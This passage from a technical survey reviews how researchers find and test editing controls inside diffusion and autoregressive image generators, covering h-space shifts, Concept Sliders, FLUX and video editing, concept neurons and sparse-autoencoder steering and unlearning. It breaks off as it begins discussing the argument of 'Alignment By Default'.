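The algebra is right, but a small effect per step can add up. The model's own noise prediction is subject to the same cancellation at every step, and over many steps it still turns noise into a face. Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found that edits also work when both terms change, and that the asymmetric update only amplifies them. But Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2023), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, repeat the earlier finding that changing both terms has a negligible effect. Both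 results could be correct if the shifts differed in size.

Kwon and colleagues train a small network to compute the shift for an attribute, $\Delta h_t$, from $h_t$ and the step number. The training objective rewards a change in the picture that matches a change in its description, as measured by CLIP, and penalises other changes to the estimated picture. They apply the shift only in the early steps, when the diffusion model determines the overall content. Adding a smile requires editing fewer steps than turning a photograph into a Pixar-style cartoon.

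### What a shift at this layer can do

According to *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, a shift optimised to make one face smile also made other faces smile. Applying the same procedure directly to the predicted noise distorted the other faces. Doubling or tripling the shift strengthened the change, and reversing the shift's sign reversed it, although training had included no reversed examples. Shifts for different attributes could also be added together.

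The shifts were similar across faces and steps. Kwon and colleagues averaged them over many faces, then also over the edited steps, and the resulting fixed block of numbers gave nearly the same edits. This fixed block is much more like a GAN direction than a separate correction for each picture would be. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports a related stability for painting styles in a latent diffusion model, where the activations for different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested.

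Kwon and colleagues also tested random changes that targeted no attribute. Small amounts of random noise added to the layer changed the picture little, while large amounts changed its content with hardly any distortion. Adding the same kind of noise to the predicted noise ruined the picture. I find this test more informative about the unmodified network than the smile edits, because nobody had optimised the random changes to look good.

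A fixed shift has separate values for each of the 64 positions in the grid, so on aligned portraits it can add a smile by changing the positions where mouths usually are. This would work less well for subjects whose position varies between images, and Haas and colleagues got weaker results on churches and bedrooms than on faces. Kwon and colleagues also edited churches and bedrooms, but their network can adapt each shift to the picture.

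The narrowest layer doesn't control everything in a portrait. Jeong and colleagues blended this layer from one picture into the generation of another, then asked 50 people which of the two pictures each attribute of the result came from:

| Attribute | Came from the picture that supplied the narrowest layer |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 94% |
| Jaw line | 75% |
| Nose | 72% |
| Expression | 63% |
| Eyes | 56% |
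| Make-up | 9% |
| Skin colour | 6% |
| Hair colour | 4% |

The arrangement is similar in StyleGAN2, whose glasses channels are at 8 by 8 resolution and whose hair-colour and lipstick channels are in much finer layers. But the percentages also depend on the blending method, which includes a step that restores parts of the other picture. The result for expression is less decisive than the smile edits might suggest. Evidently, changing one layer can work well for editing a smile even when other layers also help determine it.

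Adding a vector to this layer can also cause visible faults unrelated to attributes, because it can change the length of the layer's activation, h. The U-Net combines h with activations that arrive through shortcuts, and the overall sizes of the two are correlated (above roughly 0.3 for activations from the same picture, and around zero for activations from different ones). A shift at right angles to h and half as long makes h about 12% longer, which disturbs this relation. Jeong and colleagues avoid this by rotating h towards the new value while keeping its length the same.

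### Face directions with and without labels

Kwon and colleagues had to train a network for each attribute. Haas and colleagues instead looked for directions in the activations, using methods similar to those used for GANs. To find directions without labels, they ran a principal component analysis on the activations of the narrowest layer, as GANSpace does for W. The resulting directions apply to any picture.

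The second method without labels finds directions for one particular picture. It finds the small changes to h that most change the network's output for that picture at the current step. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to h, these directions are the unit vectors v that make Jv longest. SeFa analyzes StyleGAN's weights in a similar way, but it finds the same directions for every face. A direction computed for one picture can fit that picture better, but it may not mean the same thing in others.

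With labels, a direction is just a difference between averages. One collects h for faces that have an attribute and for faces that lack it, and subtracts:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h^{+}_{t,i} - h^{-}_{t,i}\big)$$

The labels can come from an annotated collection of photographs or from a classifier that scores generated faces. This takes little work, but biased examples cause the same problems as in InterFaceGAN. Some of the directions were entangled, and Haas and colleagues corrected them much as InterFaceGAN does, by projecting out the unwanted direction. A frozen diffusion model therefore has usable directions for facial attributes, but they are not always separate from one another.

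Searches without labels have the same problem. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) also searched the narrowest layer and found many entangled directions. It shows only those that looked roughly disentangled, so its pictures don't show how common disentangled directions are. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), Park, Kwon and colleagues edit the noisy picture $x_t$ instead, but still use h to choose the direction. They describe the space of noisy pictures as warped, and rely on the more regular behaviour of h to find directions that work for many pictures.

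The averages, principal components and trained shifts can all change thousands of numbers at once, and none of them isolates a single channel. These methods show that the layer has useful directions, which is a weaker result than finding that one of its 512 channels controls smiling.

### Controls learned in the weights

Concept Sliders, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, put the control in the network's weights. For each attribute, training produces a small add-on that modifies the existing weight matrices:

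$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

B and A are thin matrices, so the add-on contains few numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a rank of 4, they contain 8,000 numbers, but their product can change all one million weights. After training, the user sets α, which works like the strength of an edit along a direction.

The training target comes from the original model's response to words. For an age slider, c could be "person", c₊ "old person" and c₋ "young person". The modified network learns to predict

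$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) + \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c_+, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c_-, t)\big)$$

from the neutral prompt alone, where η sets the size of the change. To keep the slider from changing race along with age, training can repeat this with prompts that name different races and use the average difference. A slider can also learn from pairs of pictures, which helps with changes that are hard to put into words. Gandikota and colleagues made some of these pairs by changing style channels in StyleGAN.

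An age slider is good evidence that a small change to the weights is enough for continuous control of age, but weak evidence that the original network already had an age control. The network already responded to "old" and "young" in prompts, and training converted the difference into new weights. Training may have built the control out of many parts that previously had other functions. With the smile channel in StyleGAN2, by contrast, the researchers changed a number that the network already computed and left every weight the same.

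Kwon and colleagues' shifts fall between these cases. They leave the generator's weights unchanged, so the later layers must already be able to turn the shifted activations into a smile. But the shift was optimised in a space of 32,768 dimensions, and an optimiser with that much freedom can find effects that the network never uses in normal operation. For example, Kwon and colleagues turned pictures of churches into department stores, factories and temples, none of which were in the training data. A model trained on churches probably did not already have a control for factories.

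*GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses StyleGAN2's existing controls instead of searching for directions. The method starts from a real photograph and uses StyleGAN2 to make two copies, one unedited and one with a single style channel changed. It adds the same noise to both, passes them through a frozen diffusion model and compares their activations at the narrowest layer. Comparing the two copies isolates the edit from any errors StyleGAN2 made in copying the photograph. The method then trains one network to predict the matching change for new photographs from the style channel, the step and the current activations. As in the work of Jeong and colleagues, the edit rotates the activation vector and preserves its length.

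Sun, Guo and colleagues measured side effects with optical flow, which tracks apparent movement between two pictures, to estimate changes outside the intended area. On FFHQ faces, their method's leakage score was 0.08, against 0.18 for the method of Kwon and colleagues. Optical flow should detect a head turning when the edit was meant only to add a smile, but it probably isn't very sensitive to a change in hair colour. They also report a DCI disentanglement score of 0.76 for their own method. They give none for Kwon and colleagues' method because it has no fixed code per picture to score. Sun, Guo and colleagues' method starts from StyleSpace channels, each a single number in StyleGAN2, and turns each one into a change to a whole layer of the diffusion model. The DCI score therefore can't show that the diffusion model separated the attributes by itself.

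### Diffusion transformers and autoregressive generators

Many newer generators, such as diffusion transformers, have no narrowest layer to edit, so researchers have had to look elsewhere for directions. A diffusion transformer uses one vector, or token, for each patch, and the number of tokens stays the same throughout the network.

The closest thing to a StyleGAN style in FLUX.1 is its modulation. In each block, the network uses the denoising step and a summary of the prompt to compute numbers that scale and shift each channel of every token. TokenVerse (2025) gives individual words their own modulation. It keeps the generator frozen and trains on one captioned picture to find a vector for each word. A user can then make "hat" mean the hat in that picture and combine it with a person or a pose from other pictures. Each modulation number acts on one channel, much as a style does, but TokenVerse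 changes a whole vector of them, and it is designed to copy particular things rather than to adjust how much someone smiles.

FluxSpace (2025) needs no training. It runs FLUX with an ordinary prompt and an editing prompt, such as one about eyeglasses, and compares the outputs of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. If a is the output for the ordinary prompt and e the output for the editing prompt, the edit adds the part of e that is perpendicular to a:

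$$a' = a + \lambda\left(e - \frac{e^{\mathsf T}a}{a^{\mathsf T}a}\,a\right)$$

This resembles InterFaceGAN's subtraction, but InterFaceGAN removes the direction of a named attribute, such as age, while FluxSpace removes whatever the editing output shares with the current picture's output. FluxSpace's approach prevents some unnecessary changes but does not specifically protect age when someone adds glasses.

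*TokenDial* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of control to a text-to-video transformer. At each layer, it adds a different vector Δ, which is the same for every visual token. An optional mask limits the edit to part of the frame or part of the video. Because the vector doesn't vary with position, it can't make a face smile by changing only the area where the mouth usually is, as a fixed shift in the U-Net can.

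Some random vectors, tested before any training, behaved like crude sliders. One made a person look older, for example, but these vectors also changed identity, eyeglasses, the background or the motion. This suggests that the frozen model's token space contains directions with a visible meaning, but that a clean one is unlikely to turn up by chance. Training then adjusts the vector until the change in the video matches a target change, as measured by a separate video-recognition network, with a penalty for other visible differences.

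Large multiples of the vector damage the video, so *TokenDial* scales its effect instead. With Φ as the model's prediction, c as the prompt and ∅ as an empty prompt, the update is

$$\tilde u = \Phi(\varnothing) + s_{\text{txt}}\big(\Phi(c) - \Phi(\varnothing)\big) + s_{\text{edit}}\big(\Phi(c, \Delta) - \Phi(c)\big)$$

The last term is the change the vector makes to the prediction, and $s_{\text{edit}}$ is the slider that controls the strength of the edit. Like the asymmetric update, this method needs predictions both with and without the edit.

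Autoregressive generators predict a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. In *Attribute Token Arithmetic*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with one such generator, Infinity, which predicts a picture at 13 scales, from a 1 by 1 grid to a 64 by 64 grid. For their simplest control, they average the token vectors for "A fat" in "A fat cat", subtract the vector for "A" in "A cat", and add a multiple of the result to a prompt. This changes the cat's weight gradually.

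Yang and colleagues also train two vectors on a single picture of a fat cat, one to reproduce it from the prompt "A cat" and the other from "A fat cat". Both vectors have to supply the peculiarities of that cat, but only the first has to supply its fatness. Subtracting the second from the first therefore leaves a vector for fatness, which also works on chairs.

| Method | What changes | How researchers obtain it | How they check side effects |
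|---|---|---|---|
| TokenVerse | A vector of modulation numbers for each word | Training on one captioned picture | Scores for keeping the concept and following the prompt |
| FluxSpace | A vector of attention outputs | Calculation from two prompts | Image-similarity scores and user ratings |
| *TokenDial* | A vector per layer, added to the visual tokens | Training, with the generator frozen | Preservation of identity, background and motion, plus human studies |
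| *Attribute Token Arithmetic* | A vector added to text tokens | Subtraction of prompts, or training on one picture | Comparison with editing models and user studies |

All four controls are vectors rather than single variables. The checks also differ from attribute dependency, which measures how much each named attribute changes when the target changes by a fixed amount. A general similarity score can fall because a smile edit aged the face, moved a curtain, or simply produced a bigger smile. These methods may well be better editing tools than StyleGAN2's channels, but their scores can't show that their controls are more separate.

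*SCALEX* argues that directions in text embeddings mostly reflect language and reveal little about a model's internal picture of the world. That caution seems fair for *Attribute Token Arithmetic*, because its vector changes the instructions the generator receives. A clean edit shows that the generator responds smoothly to "fat", but reveals little about which parts of it draw a fat cat.

### Concept neurons in Stable Diffusion

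Some work on diffusion models claims to find neurons for a concept. The best-known example, Cones, by Zhiheng Liu and colleagues (2023), reports small clusters of "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion for particular subjects, such as one person's dog. These neurons are individual weights in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, rather than units with activation maps.

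The search begins with a few photographs of the subject and a loss L that is low when the model can reproduce them from a prompt. For each weight θ, it estimates what would happen to the loss if the weight shrank by a small fraction s:

$$L(\theta - s\theta) - L(\theta) \approx -s\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

If $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive for a weight $\theta$, shrinking that weight should help the model draw the subject. The method selects the weights for which this product is most consistently positive and sets them to zero. The model then draws the subject in new scenes, and combining the weights selected for several subjects can put them all in one picture.

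Switching off the tree units in Progressive GAN removed trees, whereas switching off the weights in Cones makes the subject appear. Stable Diffusion had presumably never seen this particular dog, so the weights can't have been storing it. Instead, the search found a set of deletions that turns the original model into one that draws the dog. This is a form of fine-tuning in which each weight can only stay the same or become zero. The cluster is therefore a learned control rather than a neuron that already represented the subject. It takes little space to store because only the positions of the deleted weights are needed.

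A small experiment in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bears on how concepts are arranged in the same kind of layer. The researchers treated each column of a cross-attention matrix as a neuron and changed the columns in three ways while the model drew a cat. Halving all the weights had a negligible effect. Rotating all the columns together by a small amount, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them, clearly changed what the model drew. Rotating each column separately badly damaged the picture.

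They conclude that concepts depend on the directions of these neurons more than on their sizes. The test covers only one concept and scales all the neurons at once, so a few of them could still matter far more for cats than the rest. The result is also compatible with Cones, because setting some entries of a column to zero changes the column's direction as well as its length. But if the meaning of "cat" depends on directions across a whole layer, a list of the most important individual weights won't fully describe where the concept is.

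## Sparse features as controls in text-to-image models

Looking for controls neuron by neuron is difficult because a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron were active for both cat ears and roof gables, turning it up would change both.

A common explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Each image patch contains only a few of these concepts, so each concept can have its own direction across many neurons, and the directions can overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the two values identify it. But the first neuron responds to all three, and raising its value strengthens the first concept while weakening the other two.

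Erasing a concept by editing neurons or whole layers often makes the pictures worse. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to polysemantic neurons. The poor quality could have other causes, but the argument explains why many researchers now look for controls among learned directions instead of neurons.

### Detecting and steering with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn such directions, usually without labels. For an activation vector h, it computes

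$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here σ replaces negative values with zero, and training sets the weights, the constants b and c, and the directions $d_i$. The dictionary has several times as many features as h has numbers. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. The popular TopK version needs no such penalty, because it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Afterwards, a person or another AI model names each feature by looking at the patches that activate it most.

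To detect a concept, one reads $f_i$ at every position, which gives a map of where the feature is active. To steer, one adds the feature's direction to the layer in a chosen region:

$$h'_p = h_p + \alpha\, M_p\, d_i$$

The mask $M_p$ is 1 at positions inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and α sets the strength.

Training only requires the sum to come close to h, and doesn't directly reward either use. Even if a feature is active on every horse, adding its direction might not draw a horse, because the later layers determine how the added numbers change the picture.

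### Transferring features in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that use the prompt, and they chose the four whose removal affected the pictures most. They recorded what each of these four blocks added to the network's activations while the model generated pictures for 1.5 million captions. With a 16 by 16 grid per picture, this gave 384 million vectors per block. Each SAE had 5,120 features, four times the number of channels in the activations.

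The blocks appeared to have different roles. Features in one block affected the overall composition, those in another added local details, and those in a third changed colour, texture and style. Features in the fourth, at the middle of the U-Net, had subtle effects that were hard to describe. Some style features worked in both directions. For example, strengthening one made part of the picture more orange, and weakening it made the same part bluer. StyleGAN2 similarly has one channel for both black and blond hair.

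To measure such effects, Surkov and colleagues built a test from 296 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the prompts describe a bunny and a pig, and both pictures start from the same noise. A segmentation network marks the two animals. The program then ranks features by how much their share of the total activation in the pig exceeds their share in the bunny. It adds the highest-ranked features to the bunny picture and subtracts the lowest-ranked ones. A good edit makes the picture match the pig prompt better, as judged by CLIP, while staying close to the original.

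For eight of the nine kinds of edit, SAE features gave a better trade-off than the same procedure with neurons. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved to another part of the picture. The edits could transfer 160 features at once, which the program selected using the target picture's activations. The test therefore shows that features are better building blocks than neurons, but not that a single feature is enough for an edit. Copying the whole activation, without an SAE, was also highly effective.

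Features from SDXL Turbo's one-step mode also worked in its four-step mode and in SDXL itself, which takes about 25 steps. SDXL needed one adjustment because it normally makes two predictions at each step, c with the prompt and u without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$u + s\,(c - u)$$

Suppose adding a feature shifts a prediction by δ. Adding it to both the conditional prediction c and the unconditional prediction u leaves their difference unchanged, so the guided result moves by only δ. Adding it only to c moves the result by sδ, where s is the guidance scale, and also subtracting it from u moves the result by (2s − 1)δ. With s = 5, the shifts are δ, 5δ and 9δ. This fits what Surkov and colleagues saw with a feature for tiger texture. Adding it to both predictions produced no stripes, even at double strength, and adding it to one while subtracting it from the other worked best.

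### How features change during denoising

A feature may be active at one denoising step and inactive at another. In SDXL Turbo and SDXL, however, the set of active features settled quickly and then changed little between steps. Berk Tinaz, Zalan Fabian and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained a separate SAE at each step and then related the features across steps, according to *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026). The same study also examined how edits to composition and style vary with the stage of denoising, according to *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

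Stable features don't show when the network made a decision. A layer may simply carry forward what an earlier step put there. Yeung and colleagues tried to separate the two in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by recording activations at six points in a 50-step process. For each point after the first, they fitted a linear prediction from the previous point and kept only what it missed:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

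They then trained one SAE on the first activation and the five remainders together, so that each of its 3,840 features describes a full trajectory over time. This SAE explained 31% of the variance in the remainders, compared with 18% for an SAE trained on the raw activations. As one would expect, the second SAE did better on the raw activations, explaining 58% of the variance compared with 47% for the first.

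A more informative test was to switch the prompt at a known step during generation. The few features that changed most were enough to identify that step.

A feature that is still active late in image generation may only reflect what earlier steps determined, so changing it then could have little effect. In SDXL, interventions that began later left more of the original picture intact, and style features took effect later than composition features.

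### Unused features and unrelated prompts in FLUX

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were harder to train on FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) found that a standard SAE left more than 99% of its features dead, meaning almost never active. It could still explain over 60% of the variance, because most of the variance in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions. When they rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally, the share of dead features fell below 30%.

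They also tested whether features are easier to interpret than neurons. A vision-language model was given pictures with a feature's active patches marked in blue and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then judged whether other pictures fitted that explanation. Features generally scored higher than neurons, but a few neurons scored exceptionally high. Raw neurons in a diffusion model can therefore respond to one clear concept, as some units in GANs do, even if most don't.

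Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. A feature for anime style changed the image when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it relates to what the earlier layers have produced. Similarly, activating door units in a GAN can't add a door to the sky.

Steering at all seven steps caused visible faults, so steering was limited to the first five. Subtracting a feature sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts than adding one.

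Surkov and colleagues also trained an SAE on layer 18 of FLUX and got good results by adding a feature to the output of every layer from there on. Later layers may partly overwrite a feature that is added at only one layer, though neither group tested this directly.

### Tying features to named attributes

Training an SAE without labels doesn't show which feature, if any, stands for smiling. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used supervision to match features to attributes in diffusion models of faces, dogs and churches. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the narrowest layer of the U-Net. For each attribute, they then trained a linear map from the features to a shift in that layer's activations, using a CLIP-based objective close to that of Kwon and colleagues. They took the feature with the largest weights in the map as the one for that attribute.

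To test it, they use that feature alone. At position p, the layer moves by

$$\Delta h_p = \alpha\, f_i(p)\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's column in the new map. The SAE's own direction $d_i$ doesn't appear in this formula. The feature determines where the edit applies and how strongly, while supervised training supplied the direction of the edit. A successful edit therefore shows that the feature is a good guide for a trained shift, which is less than showing that the feature itself controls smiling.

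They measured the edits with a precision ratio, the average change in the target attribute's logit divided by the average change in the other attributes' logits. The table compares one feature with the best of five other editing methods on 32 faces per attribute. It also shows how accurately a linear classifier could detect the attribute from one feature or from 16:

| Attribute | Precision ratio, best other method | Precision ratio, one feature | Detection, one feature | Detection, 16 features |
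|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.36 | 4.47 | 67.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 1.04 | 1.06 | 67.5% | 81.8% |
| Young | 1.69 | 1.82 | 65.5% | 85.5% |
| Beard | 2.06 | 2.16 | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 1.30 | 1.39 | 67.7% | 93.8% |

Only the lead for smiling is large; the others are small compared with the reported spread, which is at least 0.6 for every attribute. At a ratio of 1.06 for big noses, the nose score changed hardly more than the average unrelated score. The ratio is cruder than attribute dependency because it doesn't fix the size of the edit or divide each change by how much that score normally varies.

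He and colleagues write that 16 features detect every attribute with more than 93% accuracy, but their own results for big noses and youth contradict this. Adding features made detection more accurate but smile edits less precise. A feature that adds a little evidence of a smile may also affect other parts of the face.

### One feature per edit in D-Scope

*D-Scope* is the largest test of single features in these generators. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers of each model, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Each SAE has 18,432 features. They steered with only the 30 SAEs from layer 14, one of the middle layers. They also reused the SANA-Sprint SAEs on SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint was trained to imitate.

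A user describes the edit in words, such as "red dress", and the program looks for a matching feature. For each feature, the program takes the 64 pictures that activate it most and cuts out the patch of each picture where the activation peaks. An image-and-text network called SigLIP 2 turns the patches into vectors, and their weighted average represents the feature. The program then picks the feature whose average is closest to the vector for the description.

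With "red dress", this search can return a feature for dresses of any colour. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a contrastive search, which subtracts the vector for "dress" first:

$$r = \frac{t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})}{\|t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})\|}$$

The contrastive search gave larger average gains with every dictionary in all three models. The improvement was 40% on SANA-Sprint, 44% on SANA and 11% on Nitro.

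The 1,000 test cases pair each of 100 target concepts with ten scenes. They include turning a green dress red, making a wooden chair metal and opening a closed umbrella. A segmentation network marks the object, and the program adds the feature's direction only in that region, at every denoising step. The score is the increase in how well the marked region matches the description, as measured by SigLIP 2.

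For comparison, Xu and colleagues also generated each target picture from a rewritten prompt. They subtracted the region's average activation in the original picture from its average in the target picture, which gives a dense direction across all channels. This direction has the advantage of information from the finished target. Here are the results for the best dictionary in each model, with scores in thousandths:

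| Generator | Gain, dense direction | Gain, one feature | Share of dense gain | Change outside region, dense direction | Change outside region, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 86% | 147 | 166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 78% | 60 | 54–55 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 86% | 219 | 242 |

Averaged over all 15 dictionaries for each model, the shares were 79%, 69% and 82%. A single feature, chosen from thousands using a few words, thus achieved most of the effect of a direction built from the target picture. Colours and textures were easier to change than shapes and states, such as whether an umbrella is open.

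The absolute gains look better than a user could expect because of how the strength was chosen. For every case, the program tried ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the one with the highest score. A user would need to run the same search to get similar gains. The best of ten noisy scores also tends to be positive even for a useless direction, and the comparison includes no random feature whose strength was chosen this way. SigLIP 2 scores were used to pick the feature, choose the strength and judge the result, so an edit that scores better with SigLIP 2 than with people would still count as a success.

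These problems affect the percentages less, because the program chose the dense direction's strength by the same rule. The contrastive search's advantage is also informative, since each search used its best of ten strengths.

Improving the effect on the target did not always reduce changes elsewhere in the image. In both SANA models, the best feature changed the surroundings more than the dense direction did, even though its gain on the target was smaller. The contrastive search reduced outside changes with 14 of 15 dictionaries on Nitro and 8 of 15 on SANA-Sprint, but increased them with all 15 on SANA. In one example, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the outside change with no gain on the target. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the program selects a feature by what activates it, while the side effects depend on what the feature's direction does in later layers.

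Their survey of the 150 dictionaries also shows that accurate reconstruction does not reliably indicate how many features are usable. One SAE at layer 2 of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features, or about 280, probably because most of the variance lies along a few directions, as with the dead features in FLUX. That SAE was not in the steering test, but some of the layer 14 dictionaries had a milder form of the problem. The number of features with enough example patches to be searchable ranged from 373 to 18,298. In each model, the three dictionaries with the fewest searchable features steered worst, although beyond a certain size more features did not reliably help.

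### Removing objects with sparse features

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite kind of edit, using SAEs to stop a generator from drawing an object, such as a horse, when the prompt names one. They compared four existing kinds of SAE. Three operate on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. SAeUron learns its features without labels, while SAEmnesia and G-SAE use labels to tie each concept to a particular feature. The fourth is the SDXL Turbo SAE of Surkov and colleagues.

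The features were good at locating objects. As the model removed noise from the image, the positions where a horse feature was active increasingly matched the horse's location. The evidence is mostly pictures showing where features were active, rather than measurements of accuracy.

Suppressing the features was much less successful. SAeUron and SAEmnesia replace a feature's activation with

$$f'_i = \gamma\,\mu_i\, f_i$$

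where $\mu_i$ is its average on pictures of the object and γ is a negative number between −1 and −30. This goes much further than switching the feature off. If $\mu_i$ and $f_i$ are both 2 and γ is −10, the new value is −40, although the SAE itself never produces a value below zero. The generator's later layers then receive activations unlike any they met in training. Weaker settings damaged the picture less but left some of the object in place.

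At the median strength, Cassano and colleagues measured how many activation values fell outside the layer's normal distribution. They also used a vision-language model to check the pictures for damage such as grey patches and ghostly outlines. It flagged 1% to 2% of the pictures generated without any intervention.

Their alternative uses the SAE only as a detector. The program marks the positions where a feature for the object is more active than average, along with their immediate neighbours. It then overwrites each marked activation with one from a random unmarked position in the same picture:

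$$h'_p = (1 - M_p)\,h_p + M_p\,h_q, \qquad q \text{ random with } M_q = 0$$

Every activation thus comes from the generator itself, although some are in a new place. The table shows the effect on damage and on the benchmark's average score:

| SAE | Values out of range, suppression | Damaged pictures, suppression | Damaged pictures, replacement | Average score, suppression | Average score, replacement |
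|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% | 82.29% | 84.35% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 91.51% | 93.45% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 89.94% | 95.33% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 49.74% | 50.24% |

For the first three, the average score is the mean of how often a classifier no longer recognises the unwanted object, still recognises other objects, and still recognises the styles. G-SAE with replacement scored 94.02%, 96.11% and 95.87% on these, an average of 95.33%. The best method without an SAE, which changes the generator's weights, averaged 94.28%. With a perfect classifier, a method that did nothing would still average about 67%.

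The benchmark doesn't measure damage, so the fall in damaged pictures is the stronger evidence for replacement. People also preferred replacement to SAEmnesia's suppression in 95.5% of the judgments that picked a winner. However, they rated both pictures as bad in about a fifth of all judgments. With SAeUron, replacement barely reduced the damage for dogs and didn't reduce it for humans.

Replacement also failed to remove objects from SDXL Turbo. The pictures were cleaner because the method caused less damage, but the classifier still detected the unwanted object in 86% of them, about as often as it detected objects that were supposed to stay.

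Locating an object did not always reveal everything that produces it. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the marked positions and not their neighbours, SAeUron's success at removing objects fell from 85% to 49%. Adding a few specially chosen tokens to the prompt also brought many objects back, reducing the success rate from 84.6% to 28.3% with SAeUron's features and replacement. Evidently the generator can still draw the object, and the method only interrupts the process.

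### How far the two results conflict

The different tasks explain some of the apparent conflict between these results. *D-Scope* makes an existing dress red, while Cassano and colleagues try to remove a horse and put something else in its place. Adding redness takes only one sufficient cause, but removing a horse means disabling everything that could draw it. Similarly, switching off 20 units in a GAN made chairs smaller but did not remove them. Subtracting a horse feature also gives the generator no information about what belongs in the gap, which replacement supplies by copying the background.

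Other studies support this distinction. In SDXL Turbo, SAE features beat neurons at every kind of edit except deleting objects, and in FLUX, subtracting features removed only small details. Xu and colleagues also found removal difficult when they suppressed ten artistic styles using single features. With the best settings that preserved other content, a classifier stopped recognising the style in only 53.8% of pictures from SANA-Sprint and 44.0% from Nitro. When they suppressed the wrong style's feature, those rates fell to 3.5% and 1.2%, which shows that the right features had a specific effect. Results varied widely by style. On SANA-Sprint, suppression worked on every mosaic picture but on only 2.5% of neon ones.

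Detection was much more reliable in the same study. Xu and colleagues chose one feature for nudity using 77 labelled pictures and tested it on 118 others. Given one random nude picture and one random non-nude picture, the feature would be more active on the nude one 98% of the time.

The two groups also measured different kinds of harm. Xu and colleagues scored the match to the description and the change outside the object, but they did not count damaged pictures or check whether activations stayed in their normal range. Some of their edits may well have pushed activations outside that range. If the added direction is perpendicular to the activation, a strength of 0.15 makes the activation about 1% longer, while the maximum of 1.5 makes it 80% longer. Cassano and colleagues tested strong suppression but did not try adding attributes. An experiment that tested both strong suppression and adding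 attributes in the same model, and counted damaged pictures each time, would settle much of the remaining dispute.

Cassano and colleagues conclude that sparse features are "not inherently suitable as control knobs". This is right in that a feature can detect a concept well without being a good way to control it, and the side effects in *D-Scope* support this. The conclusion would be too strong if it meant that single features can't control anything, since many can evidently change a colour or a texture.

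Intervening on several features may work better than pushing one harder. Mazur and colleagues traced which earlier features in FLUX.1 feed into a target feature, then intervened on those. Among other things, they tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour whatever the prompt says. Annotators who didn't know which method had produced each picture judged that intervening on the traced features corrected the colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active at the same time.

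Xiahou and colleagues use sparse features to retrain the generator instead of steering it during generation. They suppress a concept's features in recorded activations, then train a single block of the U-Net to produce similar outputs by itself. On SDXL Turbo in one-step mode, this removed four test concepts more often than the best rival method, by 36 percentage points on average. The control is stored in the generator's weights, as it is with Concept Sliders.

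## Whether these controls show that networks learn human concepts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, used the tree units in Progressive GAN to support a much broader claim about how minds and machines learn. The argument, in the essay "Alignment By Default" (2020), runs roughly as follows:

1. Networks that learn only to model images contain simple internal versions of human concepts, such as "tree".
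2. This happens in many different networks.
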